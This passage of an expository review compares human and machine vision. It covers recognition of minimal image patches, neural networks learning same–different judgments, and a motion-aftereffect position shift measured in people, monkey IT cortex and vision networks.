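People's ability to recognize these patches still depends partly on the eye. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, showed people patches 3 degrees wide for three seconds. They recognized 80% of the minimal patches and 24% of the slightly reduced ones. Two further groups of five people saw the minimal patches without being able to scan them. One group stared at a central cross, and the other saw images that moved with their eyes. Recognition fell to about 30% in both groups.

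Gruber and colleagues also recorded eye movements and used a model of the retina to estimate its response as the eye moved over each patch. A classifier using the estimated response during the eye's fourth pause, about two and a half seconds into a trial, predicted with 81% accuracy whether the person would report recognizing the object. Eye speed alone did not predict this. The direction of causation is uncertain, since recognizing an object may change how a person moves their eyes.

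These results make it harder to rule out the eye as a source of the difference just because a picture is small and clear. People who cannot scan a minimal patch lose most of their ability to recognize it. However, scanning cannot give people information that the network lacks, because the network already receives every pixel. At most, scanning helps people use the information in the picture, and later stages of the brain probably help decide where the eyes go.

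### Two shapes, the same or different

Firestone's best candidate for a deep difference between human and machine vision was the same–different judgment, a task in which acuity hardly seems to matter. The viewer sees two simple outlines on a white background and says whether they are the same shape. People find this trivial, and newborn ducklings can learn the idea of sameness from a single example. The ability may also matter for recognizing objects. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) explains that someone who represents an object as a set of relations between parts need not depend on its surface features.

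Kim, Ricci and Serre tested convolutional networks on this task in 2018. The conference version of their work, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018), describes nine networks with two to six convolutional layers. The researchers trained each network separately on 23 problems from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of pictures of simple black outlines. In each problem, a hidden rule divides the pictures into two classes. The networks learned many spatial rules well, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on every problem that depended on sameness.

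Problem 20, one of the hardest, asks whether one shape is the mirror image of the other across a line midway between them. People in an earlier study by Fleuret and colleagues learned the rule from about six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance after one million.

Different problems use different pictures, so the pictures, rather than the need to judge sameness, might have made some problems hard. Ricci and colleagues therefore used the same set of pictures for two tasks. Each picture showed small square patterns of black and white pixels. The network had to judge either whether two patterns were identical or whether they lay side by side rather than one above the other. It learned the spatial rule almost immediately on every attempt. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, it failed to learn the sameness rule at all on more than half of its attempts,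 even with 20 million training pictures.

The way it failed suggests what the network had been learning. If each pattern is m pixels wide, and the picture is n pixels wide, the number of possible patterns and the number of ways to place two of them relative to each other without overlap are

$$N_{patterns}=2^{m^2},\qquad N_{positions}=\frac{(2(n-m)+1)^2-(2m-1)^2}{2}$$

Enlarging the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels wide raised the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion but hardly affected the network's performance. Enlarging the picture from 30 to 180 pixels wide, with patterns 4 pixels wide, raised the number of relative positions from 1,380 to 62,280 and made performance much worse. So the network was probably not memorizing patterns. Ricci and colleagues think it learned a separate comparison for each arrangement, subtracting one region of the picture from another at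 a fixed distance and direction. Such a network would need a new comparison for every new arrangement, whereas a person can apply one rule to all of them.

The researchers also considered whether the network's resolution was at fault, because networks lose detail as they shrink their internal maps. If so, larger pictures should have helped by placing the patterns further apart, but they made learning harder. The researchers suggest instead that people rely on attention and on grouping parts of a scene into objects, both of which may need feedback.

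### Why Firestone considered the difference deep

Firestone argued that the usual superficial explanations did not apply to this case. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits was unlikely to help. Kim and colleagues had also ruled out acuity as the cause. People and networks had the same two labels. The pictures were simple and not obviously designed for people, and several other animals can do similar tasks. Firestone compared the networks to Nim Chimpsky, the chimpanzee who never learned the syntax of sign language.

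He limited the conclusion to the kind of network tested and acknowledged that another test might reveal the missing ability. The comparison with Nim also leaves out an important difference in experience. Nim grew up among people who taught him to sign, but the nine networks started with random weights and saw only the test's pictures. An adult who learns problem 20 from six examples also has years of practice at comparing things.

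### Networks with earlier training

Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs on the same 23 problems. It reached high accuracy on all of them, including the same–different ones, with 28,000 training pictures instead of a million. This shows that a network without feedback can solve these problems. The experiment does not separate the effect of earlier training from that of depth, because the ResNet-50 was also much deeper than the networks in the 2018 study.

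With only 1,000 training pictures, the network again did worse on sameness than on spatial rules. Funke and colleagues argue that this gap is not evidence of a different kind of visual processing, because people bring far more experience to the task. Someone with no visual experience might also find sameness harder to learn than spatial rules.

A network may score highly without having learned the rule. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline. Its accuracy was 99.95%, compared with 88% for people, but fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. Puebla and Bowers found a similar problem with same–different judgments. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), their networks did well on pictures like those in training but much worse on the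 same task with pictures in a different style.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested whether earlier training could overcome this. They used four kinds of object: outlined squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They trained each network to judge sameness with one kind, then tested it on new objects of all four kinds. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a self-attention network, and started each from random weights, ImageNet training, or CLIP training, which teaches a network to match 400 million images with their captions.

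Both networks were at chance on squiggles when trained from random weights, as in the earlier work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for networks that started from CLIP. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network and objects used to teach sameness | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
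| ViT-B/16, squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The self-attention network that learned the same–different rule from squiggles applied it almost perfectly to objects unlike those squiggles. In these tests, identical objects matched pixel for pixel, so a network could have succeeded by comparing pixels. But without further training, the CLIP-trained self-attention networks were also 80–90% accurate on realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, where the same object could appear at another angle and in different light.

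The networks that learned from photographs failed completely on squiggles. Their reliance on colour and texture explains much of this failure. Tartaglini and colleagues taught the CLIP-trained self-attention network with coloured shapes, then showed it pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in outline. It called 89% of them the same. When they taught it with plain grey shapes instead, it called only 2% the same. As with the networks that learned faces without texture, removing the easier cues made the network learn to compare outlines.

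One of the best network's five training runs generalized much less well than the others, which the medians in the table do not show. The networks also used 6,400 pictures to learn what infants under a year old can learn from fewer than ten examples.

CLIP training seems to provide much of the ability to judge sameness before a network is trained on that task. When the researchers left the self-attention network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, accuracy on new objects of the same kind was between 80% and 100%. The reason could be the number or variety of pictures in CLIP training, or captions that contain phrases such as "two of". Self-attention may also help, because it lets a network compare objects that are far apart in an image in its first layers.

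*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* finds that even convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. These networks' earlier difficulty with the relation was therefore due at least partly to how researchers had trained them.

These experiments tested classifiers trained specifically to make same–different judgments, not vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. A vision-language model may have the information needed to compare two shapes and still fail to use it in its answer.

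### Inference by elimination

Standard networks can learn a general concept of sameness, contrary to earlier claims. However, small convolutional networks that start from random weights do badly at it, and even the best networks need far more examples than infants do. This difference could still be important, but it may depend on earlier experience as much as on how the system processes a picture.

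Firestone's argument was reasonable for the explanations he considered, but it left out earlier training. Ruling out some explanations does not change the relative odds of those that remain. If acuity, labels and task design have a combined probability of 60%, and a missing ability in the architecture and inexperience have 20% each, then eliminating the first three raises the last two to 50% each. A missing ability is then more likely than before, but no more likely than inexperience.

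Ruling out explanations works better for locating a difference than for showing that it is deep. People see the two outlines clearly, the networks receive them in full, and people do better, so a loss of detail in the human eye cannot explain the result. The networks' inexperience also counts as a central explanation, because it concerns what later stages have learned. The case for a central difference therefore survived even after the case for a deep one weakened.

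The nonsense patterns and minimal patches need more caution because researchers selected each set of pictures using only one of the two systems. Elimination would be more convincing if both systems were tested on pictures selected for each. For sameness, the most useful next test would give a network roughly the visual experience of a young infant, then count how many examples it needs to learn the rule. If it still needed thousands, inexperience would be a much less likely explanation.

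## A motion illusion that people have and networks lack

What a person sees in a picture can depend on what they looked at a few seconds earlier. In 1834 Robert Addams described staring at a waterfall and then at the rocks beside it, which seemed to drift upwards. The usual explanation of this motion aftereffect is that some neurons in the visual cortex respond best to one direction of motion, and those tuned to downward motion respond less after long exposure to falling water. When the scene is still, the neurons tuned to upward motion therefore outweigh them.

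Watching motion also changes where things appear to be. After someone watches stripes drift to the right, a stationary object looks displaced to the left. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues looked for this displacement in people, monkey neurons and nine networks.

### The shift in people and in IT cortex

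Seventy-nine people took part online. One group of 22 watched stripes drift to the right for 30 seconds, and for another 3 seconds before each picture. A second group of 22 watched stripes drift to the left, and the other 35 saw no stripes. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds and showed an object, such as a dog or a chair, against a natural background. The screen then went blank, and people clicked where the object had been.

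For each of the 40 pictures, the researchers compared the average horizontal position that people reported after each direction of motion:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after leftward motion}} - P_{\text{after rightward motion}}$$

The average difference was 0.33 degrees of visual angle, and each group's clicks shifted in the opposite direction to the motion it had watched. Vertical positions did not change significantly. The conversion to degrees is based on a picture width of 16 degrees, but people at home sat at different distances, so about 2% of the picture's width is a safer description of the shift.

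The researchers then recorded from IT cortex in two macaques, which saw the same pictures after 3 seconds of drifting stripes. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. To read out the object's position, the researchers used a weighted sum of the neurons' responses r_i:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i w_i r_i$$

They fitted the weights w_i and the constant b to responses recorded without preceding motion, and tested the fit on pictures they had left out. They then applied the same weights to responses recorded after motion. The picture and the weights were unchanged, so any shift in the estimate had to come from a change in the neurons' responses.

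After rightward motion, the estimated position moved 0.71 degrees to the left. After leftward motion it moved only 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two conditions was 0.84 degrees, about two and a half times the human figure.

The unequal shifts are a reason for some caution. We would expect them if adaptation moved the estimate about 0.3 degrees to the left whichever way the stripes moved, and the direction of the stripes added a shift of about 0.4 degrees one way or the other. Each recording session used only one direction, so differences between sessions might also have contributed. An earlier conference abstract from the same laboratory, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (2024), reports a significant bias against the motion with stripes that moved in four directions.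 This makes a chance result less likely, though the two reports may share some recordings.

Besides causing an overall shift in the positions estimated from IT neurons, adaptation made them agree less well with the positions estimated before it, while people's reports stayed consistent. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that areas after IT transform the position signal further before it affects behaviour.

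### A recording site is not an origin

Yakubovskaya and colleagues argue from the shift that IT does not simply inherit its position signals from earlier areas, which are laid out as maps of the retina. But this follows only if those earlier areas do not adapt to motion. If motion changes V1's responses, IT could pass on the altered signal without adapting itself.

A simple model shows why recordings from IT alone cannot settle this. Let v stand for the activity of the earlier areas, A for the way IT transforms it, and f for feedback from later areas, so that IT's response is r = Av + f. For small changes, adaptation alters the response by

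$$\Delta r \approx A\,\Delta v + (\Delta A)\,v + \Delta f$$

The first term is a change inherited from earlier areas, the second is a change within IT, and the third is a change from feedback. An electrode in IT measures only their sum. The same limit applied to the recordings in which adversarial perturbations changed firing in IT.

Yakubovskaya and colleagues list all three routes. In the first, the signal would come from the middle temporal area (MT), which specializes in motion and projects to V4, one of the areas that feed IT. They propose recording from MT, V4 and IT together, and silencing MT or V4 during adaptation. If the shift in IT disappeared when MT was silenced, adaptation within IT could not be its only cause. But MT receives much of its own input from V1, so the shift might still begin in V1.

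The cones are an unlikely source of the illusion. Stripes that drift left and stripes that drift right at the same speed deliver the same light to each cone over time, so tired cones could not make an object seem to shift in opposite directions in the two cases. The illusion requires cells that distinguish between directions of motion. In primates these are mainly in the cortex, so V1 is the main peripheral candidate.

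### Adapting one eye and testing the other

Psychologists had ways of locating an illusion long before anyone could record from IT. *Adaptation-Induced Blindness Is Orientation-Tuned and Monocular* explains that cells in the thalamus respond to one eye only, and that V1 is the first stage with neurons that respond to both. If a person adapts one eye and then looks at the test pattern with the other, adaptation confined to one-eyed cells should have no effect. Researchers express the result as a percentage:

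$$\text{transfer} = 100 \times \frac{\text{aftereffect in the other eye}}{\text{aftereffect in the adapted eye}}$$

*Tilt aftereffect following adaptation to translational Glass patterns* gives the usual interpretation of how much an aftereffect transfers between the eyes. No transfer suggests that the adapted neurons each respond to one eye, while complete transfer suggests that they mostly respond to both. Intermediate values are harder to interpret because V1 contains cells of both kinds and many in between. A transfer of 50% could come from a mixture of cells in V1 or from adaptation at two separate stages.

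Interest in how the two eyes interact in motion aftereffects goes back at least to an 1887 paper by Sigmund Exner. *Sigmund Exner's (1887) Einige Beobachtungen über Bewegungsnachbilder* (Verstraten, Niehorster and colleagues, 2015) is a translation of that paper with a commentary. Tao, Lankheet and colleagues noted in *Perception* in 2003 that studies had found anything from no transfer of the aftereffect between the eyes to almost complete transfer, depending on the test pattern and how researchers measured the effect.

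Different test patterns seem to reveal adaptation at different stages. When the test pattern is still or nearly still, researchers think the aftereffect arises fairly early, possibly in V1, according to *Dichoptic vision in the absence of attention*. *Are illusory visual phantoms seen by the motion system* explains that flickering patterns containing motion in both directions are more sensitive to adaptation at higher levels. *The motion aftereffect reloaded* (2008), a review of behavioural experiments, recordings and brain imaging, concludes that adaptation occurs at several levels of motion processing.

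Béla Julesz developed another method around 1960, using patterns that neither eye can see alone. He showed each eye a field of random dots. The two fields were identical, except that one had a region of dots shifted slightly sideways. When the brain combines the two images, that region stands out in depth. Julesz called such perception "cyclopean", after the one-eyed giant of Greek myth.

An experimenter makes a cyclopean pattern move by shifting the region from frame to frame and replacing all the dots each time, so neither eye alone receives a consistent moving pattern. Experiments since the 1960s have produced motion aftereffects this way, so adaptation after the two eyes' signals combine is enough to cause one. But ordinary moving stripes also stimulate cells that respond to only one eye, and those cells may contribute to the ordinary aftereffect.

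Neither method can show that an illusion arises beyond V1, because the two eyes' signals first combine inside V1. Failure to transfer between the eyes is good evidence for an early origin, but an illusion that transfers completely, or that appears with Julesz's patterns, could arise in V1, MT or IT.

### Where the displacement arises

These measurements of transfer concern illusory drift, and the shift in perceived position may arise at a different stage. McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues (2002) treat the drift and the shift as separate effects in *Motion adaptation distorts perceived visual position*, and later experiments found that the two effects depend on different properties of the stimulus.

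One of these properties is colour. McKeefry, Laviers and McGraw (2006), in *The segregation and integration of colour in motion processing revealed by motion after-effects*, found that illusory drift depends strongly on whether the adapting and test patterns match in colour. But according to Turi and Burr (2012), in *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans*, the displacement does not depend on colour at all. This suggests that the displacement arises after the visual system has combined motion signals from colour and brightness, perhaps in MT.

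Turi and Burr used eye movements to separate the two effects further. Seven people watched drifting stripes, then moved their eyes 12 degrees to the right before the test. The test pattern could appear where the stripes had been on the screen, which now fell on a different part of the retina, or at a new place on the screen that fell on the same part of the retina as the stripes had.

| Where the test appeared | Illusory drift | Displacement, still test for 500 ms | Displacement, still test for 50 ms |
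|---|---|---|---|
| Same place on the retina | Strong | Present | Weak |
| Same place on the screen | Weak or absent | Present | Strong |

The displacement at the same place on the retina seems to be a by-product of illusory drift, because it disappeared when Turi and Burr moved the 500-millisecond test just enough to make it look stationary. The displacement at the same place on the screen remained. Neurons in V1 respond to places on the retina, so an effect tied to a place on the screen requires information about where the eyes are pointing. Turi and Burr think this effect arises later than V1, and MT is again a candidate. However, brain-imaging studies disagree about whether MT represents places in the world, and the experiment included only seven people.

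Yakubovskaya and colleagues showed their pictures for 100 milliseconds, which is closer to the brief test, so their displacement may be mostly the later kind. Their monkeys kept their eyes still, so each place on the screen always matched the same place on the retina. Repeating the recordings with an eye movement between the stripes and the picture would show whether the shift in IT follows position on the retina or position on the screen. If it followed position on the screen, V1 would be an unlikely source.

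Ongoing motion also makes objects appear displaced, and it too seems to act at more than one stage. In *Motion-induced position shifts occur after motion integration*, Mather and Pavan compared single gratings with plaids made by combining gratings, and concluded that the shift arises after MT pools local motion signals from V1. In *Contribution of low-level motion to position shifts*, MacLeod, Cavanagh and Anstis (2024) removed contours and other trackable features, leaving only the signals that simple motion detectors pick up. Objects still appeared displaced, by about 20% as much as with a visible moving frame in one experiment and 45% as much in another. These shifts occur without prolonged adaptation, so they are only indirect evidence about the aftereffect.

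### Networks without a recent past

Seven of the nine networks process one image at a time and have no memory of recent input, so they give the same response to a picture whatever they processed before. Unless they were altered, their shift had to be exactly zero. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes the result as a "fundamental computational divide", but for these seven networks the lack of memory is a simpler explanation.

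Yakubovskaya and colleagues did go further. In five of these networks, they made each unit's response to the test picture fade as if the unit had been adapting for a time t:

$$y = C e^{-t/\tau}$$

C is the unit's original response, and τ sets how slowly it fades. The researchers drew each τ at random from a distribution fitted to IT neurons. They also tested SlowFast and ConvRNN, two networks that process sequences of frames. SlowFast had learned to recognize human actions in videos. ConvRNN has feedback connections and had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Both received the drifting stripes before the test picture.

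| System | Average shift, ΔP |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Monkey IT cortex | 0.84° |
| Five single-image networks with fading responses | Between −0.0002° and 0.002° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |

Several of the networks encoded the object's position in ordinary pictures at least as accurately as IT did.

Fading responses were unlikely to produce the illusion in the single-image networks. A single frame of stripes looks the same whether the stripes are moving left or right, so units that receive only single frames cannot respond more strongly to one direction. The fading was also random, so it was unrelated to what each unit responded to. The result shows that a general loss of responsiveness is not enough to produce the illusion, but it does not test the usual explanation of the aftereffect, in which neurons tuned to the direction of motion become less responsive.

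The SlowFast and ConvRNN results are more informative because these networks can use information from earlier frames. The results show that processing a sequence does not by itself produce the illusion. But neither network has a built-in mechanism that makes its units less responsive after prolonged activity, and ConvRNN was trained on photographs, so its training did not encourage sensitivity to motion. The researchers did not add such a mechanism to a network that already distinguished directions of motion.

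In the 2026 results, SlowFast showed a shift in the human direction, but it was only about 6% of the size of the shift in people. The 2024 abstract had reported a bias in SlowFast similar to the one in IT. It does not give the size of that bias, so it is unclear whether the two results conflict or whether the researchers later judged a similar result differently.

Video networks may also represent motion less well than the cortex does. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared them with macaque IT cortex during 300-millisecond natural videos. The networks could follow motion in these videos, but their representations broke down when the videos were reduced to motion alone, while IT activity generalized well. A network with a weak signal for direction would have little to adapt.

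In a further test, Yakubovskaya and colleagues translated three networks' responses into predicted IT responses, applied the change that adaptation had caused in IT, and translated the result back into network responses. The networks then showed position shifts like those in people and monkeys. But they had taken the change from neurons that already showed the shift, so the test shows that the networks' features can represent the illusion, not how it arises.

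Researchers could test whether an early mechanism is sufficient by placing units tuned to the direction of motion before an ordinary network, making each unit less responsive the more it had been active, and training the rest of the network to locate objects with this stage in place. If the late layers then located objects as shifted opposite to the earlier motion, adaptation in a V1-like stage would be enough to produce the shift seen in IT. Researchers could also add the same kind of adaptation at a later stage that pools motion signals, as MT does, to test whether an early origin explains the human results any better than a late one.
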